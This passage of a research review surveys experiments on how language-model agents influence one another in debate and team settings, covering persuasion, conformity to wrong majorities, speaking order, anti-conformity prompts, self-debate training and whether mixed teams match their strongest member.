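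The closest thing to such a test uses questions about etiquette. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whether a character's behavior in 2,600 short stories from 75 countries followed a stated local norm, broke it, or did neither. Seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters formed 21 pairs. In each pair, both models answered, commented on each other's answer, and answered again. The best single model varied by country.

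Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of which model would help the other. Alone, EXAONE-3 scored 63.5% and Aya-23 65.8%. After the exchange, the slightly stronger Aya reached 76.9%, while EXAONE reached only 65.2%. Aya reached 68.1% when it reflected on its own answers, so self-revision alone does not explain its improvement. In 14 of the 21 pairs, the stronger model gained more than the weaker one.

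Complementarity could account for this. At least one of EXAONE and Aya was right on 91.6% of the stories, the highest figure for any pair, so Aya could gain a lot from EXAONE despite EXAONE's lower overall accuracy. But Aya improved even more alongside Llama-3, from 65.8% to 77.5%, although at least one of those two was initially right on only 72.9% of the stories. Aya therefore correctly answered many stories that both models had first got wrong. This may be the best sign of joint competence in any of these experiments. Alternatively, criticism from almost any model may correct a habit such as rarely choosing "neither", the category in which Ki and colleagues saw the largest improvement. They did not test pairs of copies of the same model, which would help to decide between these explanations.

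Not every exchange helped. Yi-1.5's score fell from 70.7% to 54.8% after one with Aya. Ki and colleagues' main results also don't show whether the model that knew a given country better was the one that helped. With only 30 to 40 stories per country, such an analysis would be very noisy.

Specialists offer answers that a generalist lacks. *SLM-MUX* (2025) paired a small model trained for programming with a larger general one and raised accuracy on a coding test from 89.3% to 93.9%. Pairing a mathematics specialist with a general model added 3.4 points on MATH-500. A program chose between the models' answers in both cases, and neither model read the other's work. The results therefore show that the pairs were complementary, but not whether the generalist could have learned from the specialist.

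### Gains after the peer is gone

Deliberation does not change a model's parameters, so when the conversation ends, the weaker model is as capable as it was before and will probably make the same mistake again. A gain lasts only if some of the peer's text stays in the model's prompt or the model is trained further.

Saha and colleagues tried the first approach. Over five rounds, LLaMA-65B explained ten example questions, which stayed in LLaMA-7B's prompt with their explanations while it answered new questions alone. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. With the same number of examples but no explanations, it reached 59%, so more than half of the improvement came from having more examples, and the explanations added between two and three points. LLaMA-7B's own explanations lowered its accuracy.

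More recent systems let a model write notes on completed tasks for other models to read. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested this with models that control a robot and reports that notes by GPT-6-Astra more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash over 130 test episodes. With the same notes, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed scenes that it had almost never managed before. But the notes changed only the behavior they described. For example, DeepSeek sometimes set the robot's gripper to the width of the object, which is too wide to hold it, and did so equally often with and without the notes.

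Such gains can be small. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters gained about 1.3 points on each of two tests when it used notes from other models. Larger models gained little or became slightly worse.

Both models can also benefit from sharing notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank. Each model wrote rules after its attempts, and the other model then worked with a fixed copy of those rules. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude's rules. Claude, by far the stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's.

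Mistral gained more than Claude mainly because Claude had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only seven that Claude never solved. With the other's rules, each model succeeded about 31% of the time on the tasks that only the other had solved, though seven tasks are too few to give a reliable rate for Claude. The pattern resembles Nilayam and colleagues' results, where the gain depended on how often only the peer was right.

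These gains came partly from the test itself rather than from the other model's knowledge, because the model that wrote the rules received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The model that read them also faced the same tasks the rules were based on, in new conversations, and Tablan and colleagues did not measure success on new kinds of task. They work for the company that makes the memory system.

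Training can produce gains that don't depend on any text in the prompt. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) had three models produce answers together, trained each on the team's output, and repeated this up to three times. Working alone on test questions, the models improved by an average of 8.0% across 15 datasets and several ways of combining answers. In one version that used debate, the models' average accuracy on MATH rose from 73.0% to 75.8%. The strongest model also improved, from 81.7% to 84.3%, so training did more than help the weaker ones catch up with it.

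When both kinds of team used the same methods, three models trained for different domains gained an average of 19.6%, compared with 10.0% for three general-purpose models. These averages include both team scores and individual models' scores. The gains are consistent with models acquiring each other's strengths, but Feng and colleagues do not report which model improved in which domain.

It is also unclear how much the models gain from one another. Liu and colleagues trained single models on their own conflicting answers, without any stronger peer, and the models became more accurate when working alone. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared training with and without peers' responses in the prompt. Including them improved the models' final answers in debate in seven of eight cases, but improved their opening answers, written alone, in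 only five. Feng and colleagues' main results include no models trained only on their own output, so part of the 8.0% may come from the additional training rather than from teammates.

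## What makes a model accept or reject a peer's answer

A weaker model could gain from a stronger one by copying its answers. But if the stronger model copied the weaker one as readily, the two would swap answers and scores. For both to improve, each must be more likely to adopt the other's answer when it is right than when it is wrong.

How well a model judges a peer's answer depends on the model itself, the order of speaking, the number of peers that agree, and the content of their messages. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with scripted peers, which let researchers control what the model reads but involve no real exchange.

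### Susceptible receivers and persuasive speakers

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, paired seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on three tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, judging whether a remark was sarcastic, and answering yes-or-no commonsense questions. Each model first gave an answer and a short explanation. When the two disagreed, the receiving model saw its own response beside its peer's and decided again.

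Each model repeated each step ten times, so the experiment could measure a change in probability. Let $p_0(y)$ be the share of runs in which the receiver chose answer $y$ alone, and $p_1(y)$ the share after it read a peer that argued for $y$. The shift is

$$p_1(y)-p_0(y).$$

The influence score averages the positive shifts. It is 0 if the peer has no effect and 1 if the receiver always switches. A negative shift means that the receiver moved further toward its own answer. Laustsen and colleagues count these cases separately as "backfiring", which occurred in 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task.

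The main comparison used the largest model from each of four families. Most scores exceeded 0.5, so a single dissenting message often overturned a decision. The scores varied more with the listener (a standard deviation of 0.19) than with the speaker (0.10). Gemma-3-27B was the easiest to sway on every task, with averages from 0.78 to 0.89, while GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 0.28 on sarcasm. With four models and three tasks, each standard deviation was calculated from only twelve averages, so the ratio between them is imprecise.

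Across the four models, those that answered more consistently over repeated runs were, if anything, easier to sway. Gemma chose the same answer in all ten runs on about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet its score as a listener there was 0.89. But consistency is a poor sign of knowledge on this task. Gemma gave a single label to 92% of the texts in all ten runs, although the dataset is split almost evenly between the two labels. It was probably defaulting to that label, so it would lose little by switching to a peer's answer.

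Larger size did little to make models more persuasive. When Laustsen and colleagues paired large and small models from the same family, the large ones were more persuasive on average, but mainly because they were good at persuading copies of themselves. In mixed pairs, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the large ones, but small Qwen models were less effective against large ones.

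How readily a model accepts a peer's answer depends partly on what its prompt contains. On sarcasm, Llama-3.3-70B had an influence score of 0.13 over Qwen-2.5-72B. The score rose to 0.76 when Qwen's own earlier response was removed from the prompt, and to 0.53 when both models' explanations were removed but their answers were kept. Qwen evidently resisted Llama's answers because it could see its own answer and reasons. Llama barely changed in the same tests.

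The text of a peer's response also affects whether a model accepts its answer. In another test, the experimenters swapped the responses of Llama and GPT-OSS, so each model saw its own text attributed to the other. Both still tended to favor the text GPT-OSS had written. Its explanations averaged 23 words and usually gave a reason, while Llama's averaged seven words and often just asserted the answer.

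These scores count a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one, so they don't measure correctness. In a separate analysis, Laustsen and colleagues found that the exchange improved classification mostly on sarcasm and generally worsened it on sentiment, the easiest task. Small models benefited more from large peers than large models did from small ones. Size therefore predicted how useful the advice was but not how persuasive. This matches Nilayam and colleagues' finding that Qwen-7B gained more from a stronger peer without following it more readily.

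### Speaking first

*When Order Matters* studies teams in which two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model take turns speaking. Ten such teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions over four rounds, and each agent could read everything written before its turn. The stronger model always spoke either first or last.

Influence is defined differently here. It covers only questions on which the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the team's final answer matched one of them. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the final answer matched its own. That share was 58.8% when the strong model spoke last and 79.8% when it spoke first.

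Team accuracy rose much less, from 66.4% to 68.8%. The influence measure covered about 45% of all questions, so speaking first turned the vote toward the strong model on roughly nine of every hundred questions, but the team gained only about two right answers. The other changes mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, or cancelled out because the weaker models are sometimes right when the strong one is wrong.

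Speaking last reduced influence less when the capability gap was larger. The strong models were 21 points more accurate than the weak ones on average, and each additional point of gap shrank the loss of influence by about 0.39 points. In a team whose gap is ten points wider than average, speaking last would therefore reduce influence by about 17 points instead of 21. The loss of accuracy from speaking last did not shrink as the gap grew.

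The strong model's disadvantage when speaking last may have more to do with being outnumbered than with where its message appears. By then it reads two messages that probably agree, since the second weak agent is a copy of the first and has just read its answer, whereas a strong model that speaks first writes its opening answer without that pressure to agree. Hao and colleagues, whose GPT-4o agents all revised at once, found that the order in which a prompt listed the peers' answers had little effect on GPQA Diamond.

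### Escaping a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of models logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). The models discussed one character at a time, and each then decided whether to change its view of that character. This makes it possible to compare each model's view before and after a discussion.

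Agents that started in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. Those that started in an incorrect majority seldom ended up correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of these cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at least one of its teams, in only 3.6%. These corrections had the strongest positive association with the team's final score of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, especially on the harder puzzles.

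These rates mix two abilities, because a stronger model may be better at resisting pressure from its teammates or just better at solving the puzzle on a second attempt. Wu and colleagues favor the view that weak models cannot tell good arguments from bad. They had another model rate the arguments and found that agents that followed highly rated ones ended up right more than 90% of the time. This is partly expected, because a competent judge tends to give high ratings to arguments for the right answer.

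Another of their results does suggest that weak models benefit less from good arguments. On puzzles with eight characters, teammates ended up right in 80% of cases after a highly rated argument from GPT-5-mini, and in 93% after one from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. This is probably because GPT-4.1-mini was teamed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5-mini's teammates were weaker than it was.

### Conformity to one peer and to several

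Scripting the peers' answers can isolate the pressure of being outnumbered. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading what its supposed peers had chosen. The table shows how often the models replaced a right answer with the peers' wrong one. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions without answer options.

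| What the peers assert | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority, with one right dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Conformity grew with the number of wrong peers, and one dissenting peer with the right answer reduced it noticeably. Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. Models conformed most where they were least able to check an answer. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, conformity fell steeply as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.92). More accurate models also conformed less, but model size made no difference.

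Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no basis for keeping. To allow for this, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at right answers that the model had already kept against one wrong peer. Against four wrong peers, the model still gave up 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Following peers harms a model only when the peers are wrong. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured how often peers misled models and how often they corrected them. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showing each one only the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% when the peers' answers were mixed. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%. Unanimous peers therefore raised the rate of abandoning right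 answers by 47.3 percentage points, but raised the rate of correcting wrong ones by only 18.8.

Qu and colleagues caution that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have helped with them. The baseline also exaggerates the contrast. Among its six "mixed" peers, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making all six right only adds to the right answer's lead, whereas making all six wrong removes its support entirely. Without the baseline, the difference is 62.9% against 51.5%, and it varies greatly by model. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether the peers were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones.

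Larger models show the opposite pattern and are easier to correct than to mislead, so the reverse is not a general rule. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, unanimous right peers corrected 59.6% of wrong answers on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA. On each benchmark, four wrong peers overturned a smaller share of right answers. Hao and colleagues also found more benefit than harm when a right answer was available. When they equalized how many peers supported the agent's opening answer, GPT-4o agents moved from wrong to right in 33.1% of cases and from right to wrong in 24.4%.

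A more common obstacle to correction is that too few peers have the right answer. Among the GPT-4o agents that were wrong and didn't change their answers spontaneously, 49.2% had no right peer at all, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. When Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers themselves, GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with no right peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A strong model whose weaker teammates share an error is in the position of the single right peer. The reception of around 60% that Nilayam and colleagues measured in teams of three may not hold in teams where the strong model is more outnumbered.

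### Being asked again, seeing an answer and reading the reasons

To separate self-revision from peer influence, Hao and colleagues had each of five GPT-4o agents reconsider the MMLU-Pro questions on which the agents had disagreed. Each agent did this three times, always starting from the same initial answer. It reconsidered once on its own, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing both their answers and their reasons. The table covers 5,200 agent-question pairs, and each row excludes cases counted in the rows above it.

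| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Also reading their reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsideration accounts for the largest group, the 37% mentioned earlier. Of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone, it adopted a peer's answer in 29.3% after seeing only the answers. Among agents that changed their answer only after reading the peers' reasons, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Reasons still raised individual accuracy overall, because they also affected agents already counted in the first two rows. Accuracy was 42.2% after reconsideration, 44.5% with answers only and 45.9% with reasons.

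Reasons can help a model check a peer's answer, but a plausible wrong argument can also persuade it to accept an error. Hao and colleagues wrote four kinds of message for the same wrong answers and tested three models on them. When the message gave only the wrong answer, GPT-4o adopted it in 64.4% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 20.0% and Qwen3-Plus in 23.4%. A wrong argument specific to the question raised these rates to 87.0%, 37.2% and 54.4%. GPT-4o's rates are inflated because the test used questions on which it had seemed easy to mislead.

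The models reacted differently to text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing. Compared with a plain assertion that the answer was correct, it raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 64.8% to 78.2%, lowered DeepSeek's from 23.8% to 11.8%, and left Qwen's almost unchanged. DeepSeek apparently treated the lack of substance as a reason to reject the answer, as a good receiver should, but a specific argument fooled even DeepSeek more often.

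A receiver may decide to change its answer before it writes an explanation for the change. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B later changed its answer, it had already settled on the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered without peers. Llama-3.1-8B and a small Gemma model showed the same pattern, though the difference was smaller for Llama. Part of the difference may arise because the new answer usually appears in the peers' messages, whereas an agent working alone has to find it. Even so, many of these agents did not work through the problem before switching.

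Information about the speaker also affects whether a model accepts an answer. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, titles such as "team leader" drew models toward the titled peers' answer about equally whether it was right or wrong. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record had more influence than professional status in all three models they tested. A track record is the more sensible cue, provided it is accurate and comes from similar questions.

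### Instructions that make a model harder to move

The obvious remedy for conformity is to tell models to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo measured what this costs. They define resistance as the rate at which a model keeps a right answer against unanimous wrong peers, and receptivity as the rate at which it replaces a wrong answer when unanimous peers are right. They tested six methods, four from earlier research and two of their own. These are the changes on MMLU, in percentage points:

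| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a second wrong opinion ("Devil's Advocate") | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Restating the question ("Question Distillation") | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Giving the model a confident persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Asking it to reflect on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Asking it to switch only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Asking it to solve the problem before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

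Across the first five methods and the untreated models, receptivity falls as resistance rises, with the points close to a single line. The same holds on GPQA and SimpleQA. An instruction can make a model rely more on its own answer or more on its peers', but it contains no information about which is right. To avoid this trade-off, Hussain and Nielbo wrote an instruction telling the model to switch only if it could name a reason, but it did no better than the others.

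Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the receiver's position in the team. In the previous section's notation, only the peer is right on a share $S$ of the questions and only the receiver on a share $T$. If an instruction raises resistance by $r$ and lowers receptivity by $c$, the receiver's accuracy changes by

$$Tr-Sc.$$

With the figures for reflection, this is positive only if $T$ is more than about twice $S$. In the complementary pair from the 100-question example, only the stronger model is right on 30 questions, and only the weaker model is right on ten. With reflection, the stronger model would get about one more question right and the weaker model about four fewer. This is only a rough guide because the measured rates come from unanimous groups, but it suggests that firmness helps strong models and hurts weak ones.

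*When Order Matters* reports results consistent with this. In teams where the strong model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6. Giving the same instruction to the two weak agents lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and telling the strong agent to be more agreeable lowered it by 5.1. But too much deference to the strong model also reduced accuracy. When the weak agents were told to be accommodating as well, the strong model's influence rose further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%.

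Of the methods in the table, only solving the problem before answering improved both resistance and receptivity, although neither average gain on MMLU is statistically significant. Resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in the 20 subjects, such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. Neither changed much in the 37 subjects that depend mostly on recall. Hussain and Nielbo drew this distinction after seeing the results from the other tests, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

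On GPQA, where these models averaged only 36.9% accuracy, working through the problem raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.0. Working through a problem helps only if the model can do it correctly. This limits what a weak model can do with a strong peer's advice, because it most needs help on the questions it cannot solve itself. Checking a finished solution may be easier than producing one, but the peers in this experiment supplied no solutions to check.

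The timing of a model's reasoning also seems to matter. Qu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step both before and after seeing their peers' answers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, this cut the share of right answers that models abandoned from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also corrected fewer of their own mistakes. Qu and colleagues suggest that the models kept following their initial reasoning, which stayed in the conversation, even when it was wrong. This explanation fits the earlier result for Qwen-2.5-72B, which was far easier to sway when it could no longer see its own response.

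Hao and colleagues tried to intervene only where conformity was likely. They could predict fairly well from the opening answers which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but much less well whether the change would be harmful. Urging the most susceptible fifth to think independently reduced both good and bad changes and did not detectably improve accuracy. The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when given only to agents that were right but at high risk of switching, but selecting those agents required an answer key, which would not be available in real use.

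### Training on self-debate

Training, unlike prompting, can reward a model for choosing correctly between conflicting solutions. Liu and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each math problem. They then selected two with different answers, usually the two most common, and had the model read them in random order and answer again. Each correct answer earned a reward, both in the first attempt and after reading the two solutions. Neither always keeping nor always changing an answer works well under this reward, so the model has an incentive to examine the reasoning.

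To test the result, Liu and colleagues ran teams of five copies of a model on four sets of competition math problems and compared the majority vote before and after one exchange. The control models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, without the conflicting solutions.

| Model | Training | Vote before | Vote after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
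| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

Discussion had slightly harmed the largest model's vote, but now improved it by almost five points. The opening vote also improved, perhaps partly because the self-debate models practiced on more solutions. Extra practice alone less naturally explains the larger gain from discussion. However, the averages depend heavily on small tests. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, discussion changed the self-debate Qwen3-8B's vote by only 0.2 points and still lowered Qwen3-4B's by 1.1.

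Each of these teams consisted of copies of one model, so every agent read solutions in its own style from a model of equal ability. A weak model in a mixed team has to judge solutions that it might never have written itself. Self-debate training gives it no practice at this, because all the conflicting solutions come from its own attempts. Training on solutions from several models would match the task more closely.

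## Whether mixed teams match their best member

A team that includes a strong model could always match it by adopting its answers. It may fail to do so because the other members don't recognize which of them is right, or because they recognize it but still give some weight to everyone's view, as committees often do. Better information about the members would help in the first case but not in the second, where the team already has it.

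Under the earlier definitions, a team shows weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it at least matches its best member. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) use a slightly stricter standard for human groups, which show strong synergy only if they outperform their best member.

To find out why teams fall short, Pappu and colleagues ran the same teams with and without telling them which member was the expert. Let $E$ be the error a team makes, so that lower is better. The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

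$$\text{identification gap}=E_{\text{expert not named}}-E_{\text{expert named}},$$

$$\text{leveraging gap}=E_{\text{expert named}}-E_{\text{expert alone}}.$$

### Teams with one informed member

Pappu and colleagues first used three exercises from organizational psychology. In NASA Moon Survival, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon. Lost at Sea is the same task for survivors of a yacht fire. In both, the error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the team's ranking and in the official one from NASA or the US Coast Guard. In Student Body President, a team ranks four candidates. The facts everyone shares point to the wrong order, and only some hidden facts reveal the right one.

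The experimenters created the expert by giving one agent all the specialist information, so it knew more than its teammates but was not a more capable model. Each team had four agents, either all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini, or two of each, so only one of the three team types was mixed. Each agent first gave its own ranking, and then the team held four rounds of discussion and a vote. In the runs that named the expert, the experimenters instructed every agent to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change an item only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging.

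| Exercise | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made no difference in the moon exercise and little in Lost at Sea, so nearly the whole shortfall in those two exercises arose because teams failed to use expertise they knew about. In Student Body President, naming the expert removed about two-fifths of the shortfall. The last column shows a control in which all four agents had the specialist information. They did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion in itself does not make a ranking worse.

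In another version, the experimenters divided the specialist information among the four members. These teams also did badly, with an error of 29.4 on the moon exercise even when they knew who had which information. But the experimenters compared them with a single agent that had all the information, which no team member had, so this version measures how well agents pool what they know, not whether a team can match its best member.

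The wording of the instruction mattered more than the first results suggest. Pappu and colleagues used a program to search for a better prompt for the moon exercise, and the prompt it found reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone scored 13.6, so the new prompt closed two-thirds of the gap. The prompt stated that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in deliberation rather than wording, since a team that only copies has no reason to talk. Their conclusion is fair, but the result also means that these models can defer to an expert if the instruction is firm enough.

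### Compromise in the transcripts

To see what went wrong, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 conversations per exercise, all from teams that knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. In one conversation from the moon exercise, the expert explains that the portable heating unit should stay low on the list because the crew is on the light side of the moon and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent calls these points valid but proposes eighth place as a compromise.

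Teams fell further behind their expert when non-experts proposed compromises more often (correlations of 0.55 in the moon exercise and 0.69 in Student Body President) and when the expert gave way more often (0.58 and 0.61). The shortfall was smaller when non-experts deferred more often (−0.44 and −0.68). In Lost at Sea, none of the corresponding correlations was statistically significant.

Compromise may not be the whole cause even in the first two exercises. Each set of conversations combines the three team types, so if one of the two models both compromises more and ranks items worse, the correlation would appear even if compromise did no harm. An experiment that varied only the agents' willingness to compromise would settle this. The prompt search comes close to such an experiment. Its winning prompt forbade compromise, and the error fell sharply.

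A ranking also makes averaging unusually easy. If the expert puts an item in 13th place and the others put it in fifth, the team can settle on ninth. Multiple-choice answers can't be averaged, so teammates can only persuade or outvote the model that is right. The transcripts therefore explain failures on ranking tasks better than failures on most of the tests in this literature.

Averaging can help even when no member knows the answer. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. With each error capped at three orders of magnitude, the average member was off by 1.95 orders and the best by 1.80. The geometric mean of the five estimates was off by only 1.45, because some models guessed too high where others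 guessed too low. The team clearly beat its best member without any discussion. In the survival exercises, by contrast, one agent knew far more than the rest, so moving toward the others' views usually made the ranking less accurate.

### Larger teams

Pappu and colleagues repeated the three exercises with teams of two, four and eight. The shortfall grew with team size in every exercise, whether or not the team was told which member was the expert. The correlations between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. They call this effect expertise dilution.

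Every team had exactly one expert, so experts made up half of the smallest teams and an eighth of the largest. The result may therefore reflect the growing majority of uninformed agents rather than team size itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results support this reading. They enlarged teams of copies of one model, so the members' ability stayed the same. After two rounds of revision, teams of 30 scored only one percentage point lower than teams of five on GSM8K, averaged over 13 models. This suggests that when a fifth model joins a team, whether it is weaker than the rest matters more than the increase in size.

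### The comparison with human groups

According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams reliably match their expert once they know who it is, but teams of language models do not. Their evidence about human teams comes from earlier studies, as they tested no people. Some of that research supports identifying the best member. In Meslec and colleagues' experiments, strong synergy was most likely when groups learned by analogy to identify their best member and build on that person's performance.

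Human groups do much less well without such guidance. *Cognitive Distance, Absorptive Capacity and Group Rationality* notes that groups are often less rational than their most rational member. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared people and models in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*. They took 500 online chats in which groups of about three people worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. They then put groups of three agents, running on Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, through a similar chat.

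The study compared each group's average final score with the best score any member had at the start. Human groups ended below that score in 47.8% of cases and above it in 18.4%. Mixed groups of models ended below it in 30% to 41% of cases, depending on which model was in the majority, and above it in 7% to 30%. Counting ties, human groups matched or exceeded that score in 52% of cases and mixed groups of models in 59% to 70%.

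Nobody told these people who the best member was, so the result does not contradict the claim about known experts. It does rule out the simpler idea that people are generally good at finding and following the member who is right. However, the model groups followed the majority more often than the human groups did, settled on an answer sooner and were less likely to mention a choice that only one member had made at the start.

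Tak and colleagues also tried something close to naming the expert. During the discussion, a facilitator gave each agent confidence ratings for its teammates' answers, computed from the answers' true scores. Even with this perfect information, groups of identical models improved only modestly. Models therefore also have difficulty using good information about one another in tasks other than ranking survival gear.

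### Which best member the benchmarks use

The more widely quoted results of Pappu and colleagues come from five benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. They include Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, of which the experiment used only those without images. Here the teams were truly mixed. The HLE team, for example, consisted of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

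| Benchmark | Average member | Vote without discussion | Team, no expert named | Best member | Team, expert named for each question | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.3 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| HLE | 17.6 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

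Pappu and colleagues report that teams underperform their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but these figures compare the team without a named expert to an oracle, the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. On HLE, for instance, the shortfall is (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5, or 41.1%. No single member scores as high as the oracle, because different members answer different questions correctly. Their definition of strong synergy instead uses the best member's accuracy on the whole task.

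By that definition, the teams did far better, finishing within two points of their best member on four of the five benchmarks. On 100 questions, a two-point gap could easily be chance. The clear failure was MATH-500, where the team scored 63% and GPT-4o-mini alone scored 73.5%. All five teams showed weak synergy.

The paper's conclusion also gives the range of 6.3% to 41.1% for teams that knew who the expert was. But when recalculated for those teams, the shortfall from the oracle ranges from 3.7% on SimpleQA to 24.2% on HLE.

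The HLE results are the best evidence that discussion need not hold a strong model back. GPT-5 scored 29% there, and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. A vote on the opening answers scored 14%, but the team scored 28% after discussion. The weaker models must have switched to better answers on many questions, although nobody told them which teammate to trust. On MATH-500, discussion improved the vote by only two points. GPT-4o-mini's teammates there were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the last two solved little more than a third of the problems. Models that weak may be unable to follow a correct solution, as Wu and colleagues suspected in the knights-and-knaves experiments.

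### What the hint contained

Teams beat their best member by 1.5 to 8 points on four of the five benchmarks when the experimenters named an expert for each question. The experimenters used the answer key to choose this expert. They picked a model that had answered the question correctly, at random if there were several, and used the strongest model only when all four were wrong. In the SimpleQA prompt, they also told the team that the expert's first answer was "known to be correct". This method can't be used on a new question, because it requires already knowing the answer.

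With the hint, the benchmark shortfalls can be split in the same way as the errors on the survival exercises. A team that always followed the hint would score as high as the oracle, so any remaining shortfall is a failure to use known expertise.

| Benchmark | Total shortfall from the oracle (points) | Removed by naming the expert | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
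| SimpleQA | 11.3 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| HLE | 19.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
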